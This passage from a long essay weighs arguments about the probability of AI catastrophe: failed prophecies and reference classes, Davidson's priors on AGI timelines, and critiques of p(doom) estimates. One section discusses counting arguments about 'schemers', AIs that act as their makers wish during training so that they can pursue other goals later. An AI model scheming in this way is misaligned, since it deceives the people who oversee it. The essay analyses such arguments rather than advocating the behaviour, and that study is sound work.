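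A commenter under the essay about Wulky added that if courts accepted the commissioner's word, he would have more to gain from lying, so his word would become less believable. Warnings about AI may likewise deserve closer scrutiny as they bring their authors money and political influence.

Proponents can answer that a court is the wrong model for preventing a disaster. Judges deal with harm that has already happened, and they can release a prisoner if they were wrong. Drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows it is acceptably safe, even if nobody has proved that it kills. That precedent supports putting the burden of proof on AI companies even if the danger is far from certain. It counts against the critics' demand that Yudkowsky provide experimental evidence, but it also poses a difficulty for him. A drug company can meet its burden by running a trial, whereas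 he says that no trial on a weaker system could show that a superintelligence is safe.

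## Whether past failed predictions of the end count against it

In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw proposed judging the singularity by its reference class, meaning how often similar cases had turned out as people expected, without weighing any of Yudkowsky's arguments. Taw wrote that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, had a "consistent 0% success rate", and that beliefs in almost omnipotent beings had done no better. Taw put the singularity in both classes, so gave it a very low probability and was puzzled that so many LessWrong members thought it likely.

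Psychologists call this taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means judging a case by its own causes and details. For everyday plans, experiments favour the outside view. In one experiment, people asked exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so thinking about the details had made the forecasts worse. Taw suspected that clever people who reason at length about AI make the same mistake.

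Other users objected that farming and the Industrial Revolution had each brought a new world. Taw answered that those changes were gradual. A better answer is that hardly anyone predicted them, so they barely affect Taw's count of failed predictions. A long record of such failures is compatible with a history full of upheavals that nobody saw coming. The record is a reason to distrust people who announce a new world, but it doesn't show that the present one will last.

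### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepted the experiments but denied that taw was doing the same thing. Suppose a student has planned three times to finish an essay about ten days early, and each time has finished only a day or two early. If she now plans to finish eight days early, we should expect her to finish about one day early. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. This prediction works because the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and all of them have much the same causes. A prophecy in the Book of Daniel and a forecast about software don't meet that condition.

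When the cases are less alike, people can pick the reference class that gives the answer they want. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis." The economist Robin Hanson grouped advanced AI with about four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the point when human design began to replace evolution.

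| Reference class | Some members | How often it happened | Why the count may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies | Never, by taw's count | Most had no mechanism that anyone could examine |
| Fears that a technology will end civilisation | Air war, overpopulation | Never so far | Few cases, and people acted on some warnings |
| Technologies that experts called impossible | Aircraft, nuclear energy | Many times | People forget the ones that really were impossible |
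| Jumps in the growth rate | Farming, industry | About four times | They concern speed and say little about survival |
| Arrivals of a more capable species | *Homo sapiens* among other humans | Often fatal to the less capable | Nobody designed or trained the newcomers |

Yudkowsky preferred to drop reference classes and reason from causes to weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast. Hanson replied under the essay that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the conversation, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't. More importantly, Hanson argued that reasoning from causes relies on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that one can ask how well people have done when they used those abstractions before.

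Hanson's question is a good one, because many failed prophets had reasons too. William Miller, an American farmer, calculated from a passage about 2,300 days in Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. He did the arithmetic correctly but started from false premises. Yudkowsky shows that taw's reference class cannot settle the question, but a forecaster who ignores every reference class has nothing to check his reasoning against. A more modest use of the outside view is to take a starting probability from the class and then adjust it for the details of the case.

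### Fears of technology since 1914

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, uses a closer reference class than taw's. It compares popular fears that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, and leaves out religious prophecy. Landau-Taylor dates the first of these fears to just after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Later generations feared worldwide fallout, a nuclear winter, mass starvation from overpopulation, industry running out of metals, and a planet too hot to live on.

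According to Landau-Taylor, these fears develop in much the same way. Intellectuals describe, usually correctly, a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists repeat the description without the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the weak step is always the inference from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and he sees the same weakness in forecasts about AI.

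This is more useful than knowing that every past prediction failed, because readers can check a new argument for the same fault. It counts against anyone who says when superintelligence will arrive, but less against Yudkowsky, who, as Landau-Taylor notes, deliberately gives no dates. Landau-Taylor also accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits, and that technology has become more destructive since 1918.

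Some of the predictions on his list have not clearly failed. Nuclear winter was predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war, so that prediction has not been tested. His better evidence against nuclear winter concerns separate steps in the argument for it. He says that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that wildfire smoke in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. Yudkowsky's argument is also conditional, and similar tests could weaken or strengthen its steps.

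The newsletter Pessimists Archive (2023) compared a *Time* article by Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction, made more than fifty years earlier, that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." Unlike Ehrlich, whose deadline passed without the end coming, Yudkowsky has no missed deadline to explain, but he also has no successful prediction to cite.

Critics also misread some deadlines for preventing a disaster as predictions of when it will happen. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* (2026) recalls a 2018 retweet by the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, which people took to mean that humanity had until 2023 to solve the problem. In 2023 the activist Charlie Kirk and others pointed out that we were all still here. That doesn't refute the warning, just as a smoker who is alive at fifty-one doesn't refute a doctor who told him that after fifty it would be too late to quit.

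The scenario *AI 2027* needs the same care. 2027 was its authors' most likely year for the arrival of AGI, but their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032, and the AI in the scenario doesn't kill everyone until mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out in November that their most likely year was about six weeks away. Suppose they gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and a sceptic gave it 1 percent. They then gave an 80 percent chance to the year passing without AGI, and the sceptic gave 99 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. That outcome would be slight evidence against their timeline and almost none about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

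### The argument from coffee

In *the doomers were right*, algon33 recalls that Yann LeCun once compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The argument is that people have always feared new things and the world has thrived anyway. In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone finds this convincing. Everyone already knew that some fears had been mistaken. Others were justified, and people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until they had done great harm. Anyone who uses coffee as evidence has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thought that nobody had done this, and that it might be impossible.

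Alexander then found the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about AI, tells how Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but it only shows that experts have been wrong at least once, which nobody doubted.

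How much we can learn from an example depends on how someone found it. Anyone who goes looking for a false alarm should expect to find one, whether false alarms are common or rare. A warning drawn at random from all the warnings ever given would be a little evidence of how common they are. Landau-Taylor's list is better evidence than a single story about coffee, but he also chose the fears on it because they were popular and had not come true.

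The coffee story doesn't work as an example of a false alarm. Alexander notes that kings and queens feared coffee houses because they might lead to revolution, and people did organise in them before the French Revolution. Anyone counting failed warnings has to establish what people were warning about in each case.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 10 percent

Suppose a reader is impressed by the failed prophecies and gives any new warning of human extinction a probability of 1 in 1,000. She could get that figure from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next case a chance of 1 in n + 2 after n failures and no successes. With 998 failed prophecies, that is 1 in 1,000. The rule treats the new warning as drawn from the same population as the failed ones. Yudkowsky disputes this, but the reader can still start from 1 in 1,000 and see how much other evidence changes it.

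A probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, and 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. To get from one to the other, she needs

likelihood ratio = (1/9) ÷ (1/999) = 111

So she is looking for something that every true warning has and more than 99 percent of false ones lack.

Requiring a mechanism that outsiders can examine would rule out most religious prophecies. If every true warning has such a mechanism and a tenth of false warnings do, the likelihood ratio is 10. Alarm among the people who know the technology best might add more evidence. If we would find it in 60 percent of true warnings and in 5 percent of the false ones that have a mechanism, its ratio is 12. Multiplying the two ratios gives 120, which is just enough.

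But Landau-Taylor's history suggests that experts were alarmed in more than 5 percent of the false cases with a mechanism. Szilard himself popularised the fear that radioactive cobalt could make the Earth uninhabitable, and scientists developed the theory of nuclear winter. If the figure is 30 percent, expert alarm has a ratio of only 2, which lowers the total to 20 and the probability to about 2 percent. To reach 10 percent, the reader would need further evidence with a ratio of about 5.5, which would have to come from the steps of the argument and from experiments on AI systems.

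She also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If she starts with a narrower class, such as technological dangers that worried experts at the time, her starting probability already includes the mechanism and the experts' alarm. That probability may be higher, but she has less evidence left to add.

To reach Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent, the ratio has to be about 199,000. Failed prophecies therefore count much more against near-certainty than against serious concern.

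Forecasters disagree widely about how strong the evidence is. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.38 percent. A group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. If both groups had started from 1 in 1,000, the first would have needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 4 to reach its estimate, and the second about 440. The second group was forecasting a broader event over a longer period, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

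### Who would be left to count

Proponents also reply to taw that if a prediction of human extinction had ever been right, nobody would be alive to record it. People who look back will therefore always find that such predictions have failed, however dangerous the past was.

Suppose humanity had faced twenty predicted dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Its chance of surviving all twenty would have been about 12 percent. If the dangers had been imaginary, it would have been certain to survive. But anyone alive to count the failed predictions would find twenty in either case. On this reasoning, the count has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the dangers were imaginary.

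Philosophers disagree about whether this is right. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have lived to observe any other result, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. If we should reason about our own survival as the prisoner does, the twenty failed predictions favour, by about 8 to 1, the view that the dangers were imaginary. Even then, none of those dangers was a superintelligence, so the failures are weak evidence about what one would do.

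At most, then, the survivorship reply stops us from counting the absence of past human extinctions as evidence, and only a small part of taw's class consists of predictions of extinction. Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone in the West believed humanity was indestructible. Most of the old prophets foretold a judgment or a new kingdom, and people would have noticed if either had come. The famines Ehrlich predicted and the ruined Europe Baldwin predicted would also have left many witnesses. The reply doesn't apply to any of these failures, or to a missed date for something else people would live to see, such as the arrival of AGI.

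Survivors can also count disasters that fell short of extinction. If humanity had often come close to dying out, we would expect the record to show many catastrophes that killed a tenth or a half of all people. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that applies the same idea to AI. In it, AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. We can observe the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger ones. We would learn less if Yudkowsky is right that a dangerous AI will do nothing alarming until it can win.

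The reply also doesn't address the evidence about how such beliefs spread. *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026), a column in Il Foglio, describes a summer of despair about the climate that lifted when the weather cooled. Warnings about AI came next, followed by a *New York Times* feature on apocalyptic fascism. If people's fear follows the news and the seasons, widespread fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, though it isn't evidence that AI is safe either.

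### Warnings that came true and warnings that worked

Some warnings of disaster have been right. Alexander lists the Second World War and AIDS among the mass deaths that people foresaw, though few did so decades ahead. Other warnings were only partly right, so they don't fit a count that sorts predictions into right and wrong. Baldwin was right that air forces would destroy whole cities, but wrong that civilisation would end. Early climate warnings were fairly accurate about temperatures decades ahead and somewhat less accurate about the effects, according to a *New York Times* essay that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarised in September 2026.

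Other predictions failed because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the worst of the predicted damage never came. Landau-Taylor lists ozone damage, smog and acid rain among the problems that industry was able to solve, but he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements in pollution control. The ozone warning should not count as a false alarm, because it helped prevent the damage it predicted.

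The Covid pandemic is a partial example. The essay that Antena 3 summarised says that only a third of Americans had caught the virus when mass vaccination began in December 2020, largely because of the restrictions. Millions of people around the world still died, but the early curves did not keep rising as people had feared.

This defence is open to abuse, since anyone whose prophecy fails can claim that the warning saved us. Sometimes a comparison can test the claim. Before the year 2000, companies spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits. Many small firms did little and also had few problems. This suggests that the danger was smaller than people feared, unless suppliers had fixed the software for them. Ehrlich has a weaker claim to have prevented the famines he predicted. Higher crop yields did much to prevent them, and plant breeders had begun developing the new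 varieties long before his book came out. In other cases nobody can tell. Schliesser says he wouldn't know whether the threat of mutual destruction helped to prevent a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky wants his own prediction to fail in this way, through a treaty that stops the research. If governments adopted it and everyone lived, a later critic could add him to the list of failed prophets, but survival alone would not show who was right. The ozone scientists had better evidence, because they could measure the hole over Antarctica and trace it to chlorine. To make a comparable case, supporters of a treaty would have to show that AI systems too weak to do much harm already have the fault they fear, and that it gets worse as the systems become more capable.

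## Whether any starting probability can be justified

A reader who starts from the record of failed prophecies gives a single number to two events: someone builds an AI capable of threatening humanity, and that AI then kills everyone. The chances multiply, as with the two kinds of p(doom) distinguished earlier. Someone who gives arrival within ten years a 50 percent chance, and catastrophe after arrival a 10 percent chance, ends up at 5 percent. So does someone who gives arrival only a 5 percent chance but thinks catastrophe would certainly follow. These two people agree on the total but disagree about both events, so different evidence would change their minds. Arrival and catastrophe therefore need separate priors, and the prior for arrival is much easier to defend.

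### How long to expect to wait

Davidson (2021) wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she hears how much effort and computing power went into the research, and that nobody has yet built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability she should give to somebody building AGI by a given year.

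Davidson begins with Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1 in n + 2 after n failures. At the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. He rejects this result because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. The rule's answer also depends on the length of a trial. The ten-year figure falls to 83 percent with two-year trials and rises to 99 percent with monthly trials.

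He therefore replaces the 2 with a number m, so that the chance of success in the first year is 1/m. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + m), and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

k ÷ (n + m + k − 1)

The formula comes from multiplying each year's chance of failure. The chance of failing next year is (n + m − 1)/(n + m), the chance of failing again the year after is (n + m)/(n + m + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, so the chance of k failures in a row is (n + m − 1)/(n + m + k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success.

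In 2026 n was 70. With Laplace's m of 2, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent. With Davidson's central choice of 300, it is 10/379, or about 3 percent. Choosing m also amounts to guessing how long the project will take, because a field with a first-year chance of 1/m has an even chance of success within its first m − 1 years. If m is 300, someone in 1956 should have given the field an even chance of succeeding within about three centuries.

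Davidson favours values of m from 100 to 1,000, and he gets them by comparing AGI with four kinds of case.

| Kind of case | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
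| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable conjectures in mathematics | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For ambitious technologies, he lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

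The estimate also depends on how trials are defined and when counting starts. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in computing power, many more trials fit into the coming years, and Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 percent to 15. One might also start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. With m at 300, that lowers the estimate to about 0.2 percent, but it rises back to about 3 percent if ancient years are given less weight because technology advanced so slowly then. Davidson's overall estimate was 8 percent by 2036, and he found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

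A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong summary, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. The objection is right about how research works, since researchers build on earlier results rather than making a new, independent attempt each year. Davidson accepts that the trial model is unrealistic. He replies that his results depend mainly on the inputs and would change little under another model, though he calls this argument inconclusive. His method is best read as a systematic way to show how little we can infer from the passage of time alone.

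The woman in isolation also lacks the most useful evidence, because Davidson deliberately leaves out how close researchers have come to AGI. Suppose she returns in 2026 and judges that the abilities she sees in AI systems are 30 times as probable if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. Her probability that AGI is that close then rises from 3 to 45 percent with m at 300, and from 12 to 81 percent with m at 2. A second independent observation of the same strength would bring the two figures to 96 and 99 percent, and the choice of m would hardly matter. The 30 is only an illustration of how specific evidence can displace a prior like Davidson's. His own work has also become more specific. He now works at the research group Forethought, whose page on him lists a 2026 article arguing that shortages of data will slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

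### Counting possible goals

There is no record of what superintelligences do, so proponents often count possibilities. Yudkowsky's short version is that most possible minds would not be friendly. Joe Carlsmith has set out a more careful version about "schemers", AIs that act as their makers wish during training so that they can pursue something else later. An AI needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without scheming, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now helps it get whatever it wants. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

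Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. Elsewhere, the probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, a problem philosophers call partition dependence.

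| How someone divides the possibilities | Chance that the AI's goal is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Aligned, or not aligned | 1 in 2 |
| The intended goal, a near miss such as winning approval, or something unrelated | 1 in 3 |
| A list of 1,000 goals, one of them acceptable | 1 in 1,000 |
| A list of a million goals, one of them acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The AI is the same in every row. A list of goals has no natural length, though a proponent may feel that a long list is more natural than the bare choice between "aligned" and "not aligned". "Make paperclips" can be one entry, or a thousand entries for a thousand sizes of paperclip, and "help people" can be divided in the same way.

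*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then choose a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If you choose its two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats its possibilities evenly, so "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the method.

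A commenter under the post argued that almost any way of spreading probability over possible minds would give the friendly ones a tiny share. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments and was open to the same objection.

Some use of the principle is hard to avoid, however. If detectives know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder, they should give each resident a 1 in 1,000 chance of guilt, not a 50 percent chance on the ground that he either did it or didn't. Counting by person makes sense because a person committed the murder and no evidence yet singles one out. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a general rule of this kind, that the principle applies only to whatever explains the other facts. Belrose and Pope doubt that goals qualify, because they expect a trained network to be a bundle of habits set off by different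 situations, which people may or may not find it useful to describe as a goal.

Belrose and Pope use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since both aims would have fed its ancestors equally well. They think the question has no precise answer and doesn't need one, provided the frog behaves suitably wherever it is likely to find itself. That answer works for a frog in its pond, but what the frog is aiming at matters a great deal if someone flicks black pellets past it. Proponents think an AI's first real chance to take power would be a similarly new situation.

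### What training selects for

Belrose and Pope's best argument is a parody of counting arguments. Suppose researchers train a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of four-digit numbers. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answers to the rest, and nearly all such functions get most of the rest wrong. Counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums. But networks trained on this task in 2022 learned to add numbers they had not seen.

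Another group deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often very similar to the good network that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training strongly favours networks that generalise, even though many similar networks don't.

Defenders of counting answered that the method is sound, but that the parody counts behaviours when it should count networks, and more networks carry out simple rules than complicated ones. If a network is a string of 20 bits and the general rule for addition takes 5 bits to write down, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 different networks follow that rule. Memorising the training answers takes 12 bits, and the other 8 determine what the network does with new sums, which allows 256 networks that all behave differently. So 256 of the 257 possible behaviours fail on new sums,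 but more than 99 percent of these networks succeed.

This rescues the counting argument by adding a fact about networks, which Belrose and Pope say it lacks. A LessWrong commenter asked what the counting still contributes once simpler goals get more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60 percent.

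The general form of the argument is

chance of an acceptable goal = total weight of acceptable goals ÷ total weight of all goals

where a goal's weight is how strongly training favours it. Take 1,000 goals, of which one is acceptable. If all the weights are equal, the chance is 0.1 percent. If training favours the acceptable goal 1,000 times as strongly as each of the others, the chance is about 50 percent, and at 100,000 times it is about 99 percent. The length of the list matters much less than the strength of the selection.

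Biology gives an example of strong selection. In a reply under the May 2026 post, its author points out that most possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet real creatures that clever usually have legs, because legs helped their ancestors. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens this style of reasoning to creationism. Creationists calculate that working proteins are a tiny share of all possible proteins and wrongly conclude that nature could never have found one by chance, because they ignore selection. A proponent can accept this and still ask whether training selects for caring about people or only for appearing to care.

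A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay argued that an appeal to simplicity is not reassuring. If an AI understands its training and plans ahead, then "have some goal, and score well for its sake" is a short instruction that leaves the goal free to be nearly anything. The commenter agreed that counting would be negligible evidence unless there were other reasons to consider scheming a realistic possibility. Belrose and Pope argue that scheming is unrealistic because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it can now win. The commenter replied that a superintelligence is by assumption good at long-term planning and deception, so training must already have overcome that tendency.

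The counting argument therefore shows that a good outcome requires strong selection, but it doesn't show how strong the selection will be, so it cannot support a figure of 99.5 percent. Refuting the argument doesn't support Belrose and Pope's final estimate either, which is a chance of perhaps 0.1 percent or less that scheming arises spontaneously. A refutation removes one reason to expect a danger, but a very low probability needs positive evidence, such as their claims about the functions that networks tend to learn. Their estimate also covers only scheming. An AI that openly sought approval and later found a harmful way to get it would be misaligned without having schemed.

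### The case against using any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to the whole practice of estimating p(doom). They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and they want governments to demand evidence for p(doom) estimates too. They see only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic.

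Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as insurers do when they price a driver's policy using the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past case resembles extinction by AI closely enough. People have compared it to the Industrial Revolution and to the extinction of animal species, but in their view neither comparison shows whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would not help either, because there have been too few to establish a trend and they involve present systems, while the worry is about future ones.

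Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they know enough physics to estimate how often much larger ones will strike and how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, people have estimated how much computing the human brain does and assumed that an AGI would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid calculation. It also addresses only the arrival of AGI, not whether AGI would cause a catastrophe.

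That leaves the forecaster's judgment, but even a good record gives us little reason to trust it on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and a rival who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which of them is better, and under another about a trillion. So a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million can still have an excellent record.

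This is a serious problem for estimates around 1 percent. It is less serious for estimates near certainty, because a forecaster who says 99.5 percent about things that happen a fifth of the time will soon have a very poor record. Still, skill at other questions may not carry over to this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise or a private guide, but they argue that a government can legitimately restrict what people may do only if it gives them a justification that doesn't rest on somebody's hunch. Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities help policymakers because others can check who has been right about AI progress. That is a good defence of forecasts about when advanced AI will arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept it, since they welcome predictions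 about specific milestones. It is a weaker defence of estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because no earlier question is much like that one. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode from a proponent, dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian ideas.

Another objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that AI risk has no baseline like the one for asteroids. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out has a clear meaning if we assume that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI would not exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do as they are told. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster, and a government that acts on the estimate may change the probability.

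The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He argues that a civilisation's future depends on knowledge its members have not yet created, and that if they could foresee that knowledge they would already have it. People in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they had no view of how probable either was. Deutsch accepts the odds in Russian roulette, where the gun determines the possible outcomes, but rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has an even chance of surviving this century.

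Deutsch's argument undermines confident timetables and counts against anyone who is sure that nobody will find a way to align a superintelligence, but it undermines confidence in safety just as much. People also have to act before the new knowledge exists. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, an essay that rejects calculating expected benefits, recommends proposing possible actions, criticising them, and choosing the one that best survives. Sensible committees work this way, but one obvious criticism of an action is that it will probably go wrong, and a committee that weighs such criticisms is comparing likelihoods even if nobody writes down a number.

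### Why uncertainty is not safety

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends putting probabilities on one-off events, such as people landing on Mars before 2050 or AI destroying humanity this century. On the frequentist view, a probability describes a long series of trials, and neither event belongs to one. Alexander replies that we already distinguish "unlikely" from "extremely unlikely" in such cases, and that a number only makes the distinction clearer. Some people who put numbers on one-off events also turn out to be well calibrated. A number doesn't have to show how much its author knows, either. Someone can give a 50 percent chance of heads to a fair coin, and also to a coin she knows is heavily biased without knowing which way.

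This defence doesn't settle most of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle, but object to how little evidence supports these particular numbers. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that answers his arguments one by one, the hosts say they aren't defending frequentism either.

Alexander had argued with Tyler Cowen about this in March 2023. Cowen wrote that nobody has been good at foreseeing the long-run effects of a radical new technology, and that people who saw the first printing presses could not have worked out what would follow. He recommended radical agnosticism about AI and favoured going ahead. Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He pointed out that if astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching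 the Earth, we would have no idea what to expect, but we would not conclude that we were safe.

The starship example is a reply to anyone who treats ignorance as reassurance, but Cowen had other reasons for his view. He thought that stopping carries dangers too, including that China might build the technology first. He also thought that a long list of imagined disasters will always sound more persuasive than an account of how people might muddle through. Alexander wrote that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This is the same reasoning as in the "aligned or not aligned" row of the table, and it has the same flaw. The starship makes us nervous because we have some evidence about what happens when a stronger party arrives.

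Cowen has also asked pessimists whether they are betting against the stock market, since prices combine the judgment of many people with money at stake and show no sign of approaching catastrophe. A pessimist could not collect on a bet that pays out after everyone is dead, but could still benefit by borrowing now and spending the money before then. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expected either extinction or great wealth from AI would save less and borrow more. If many people expected either, they reasoned, long-term interest rates would rise, but they found no such rise.

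How much this proves depends on the size of the risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, so lenders would want roughly one extra percentage point of interest. Rates move that much for many other reasons, and few lenders think about extinction at all. A 99.5 percent chance over the same ten years is about 41 percent a year, and its effect on interest rates would be obvious. Investors plainly don't think extinction in the coming decade is nearly certain. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of extinction but gives no date, and he would say that investors, like nearly everyone else, are wrong about AI.

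### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who distrusts a single number can give a range. Bates does this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, written for an AI risk contest whose sponsors considered 7 to 35 percent a reasonable range. He argues that averages mislead when a forecast multiplies several steps and each step is uncertain by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

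A range of estimates can include information that a single probability leaves out. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 40 percent risk. The ordinary average is about 20 percent, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the high figure, is 2 percent. Both summarize the same opinion. If she has to bet today on whether catastrophe will happen, she should use 20 percent, because she thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 40 percent. But the wide range also shows that research into whether alignment is easy or hard would be very valuable, and that she should expect the results to change her estimate a lot.

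One can also refuse to settle on a number. A commenter on the May 2026 post offered its author an imaginary bet, supposing that the outcome of superintelligence would not affect either of them. The author would win a billion dollars if superintelligence spared everyone and pay one cent if it did not. The commenter said that anyone who takes the bet has a probability after all. The author more or less agreed, but described being unwilling to bet at around even odds and more willing as the odds became more lopsided. Someone with a range of probabilities would behave this way, and it is consistent as long as they admit that the range has upper and lower limits.

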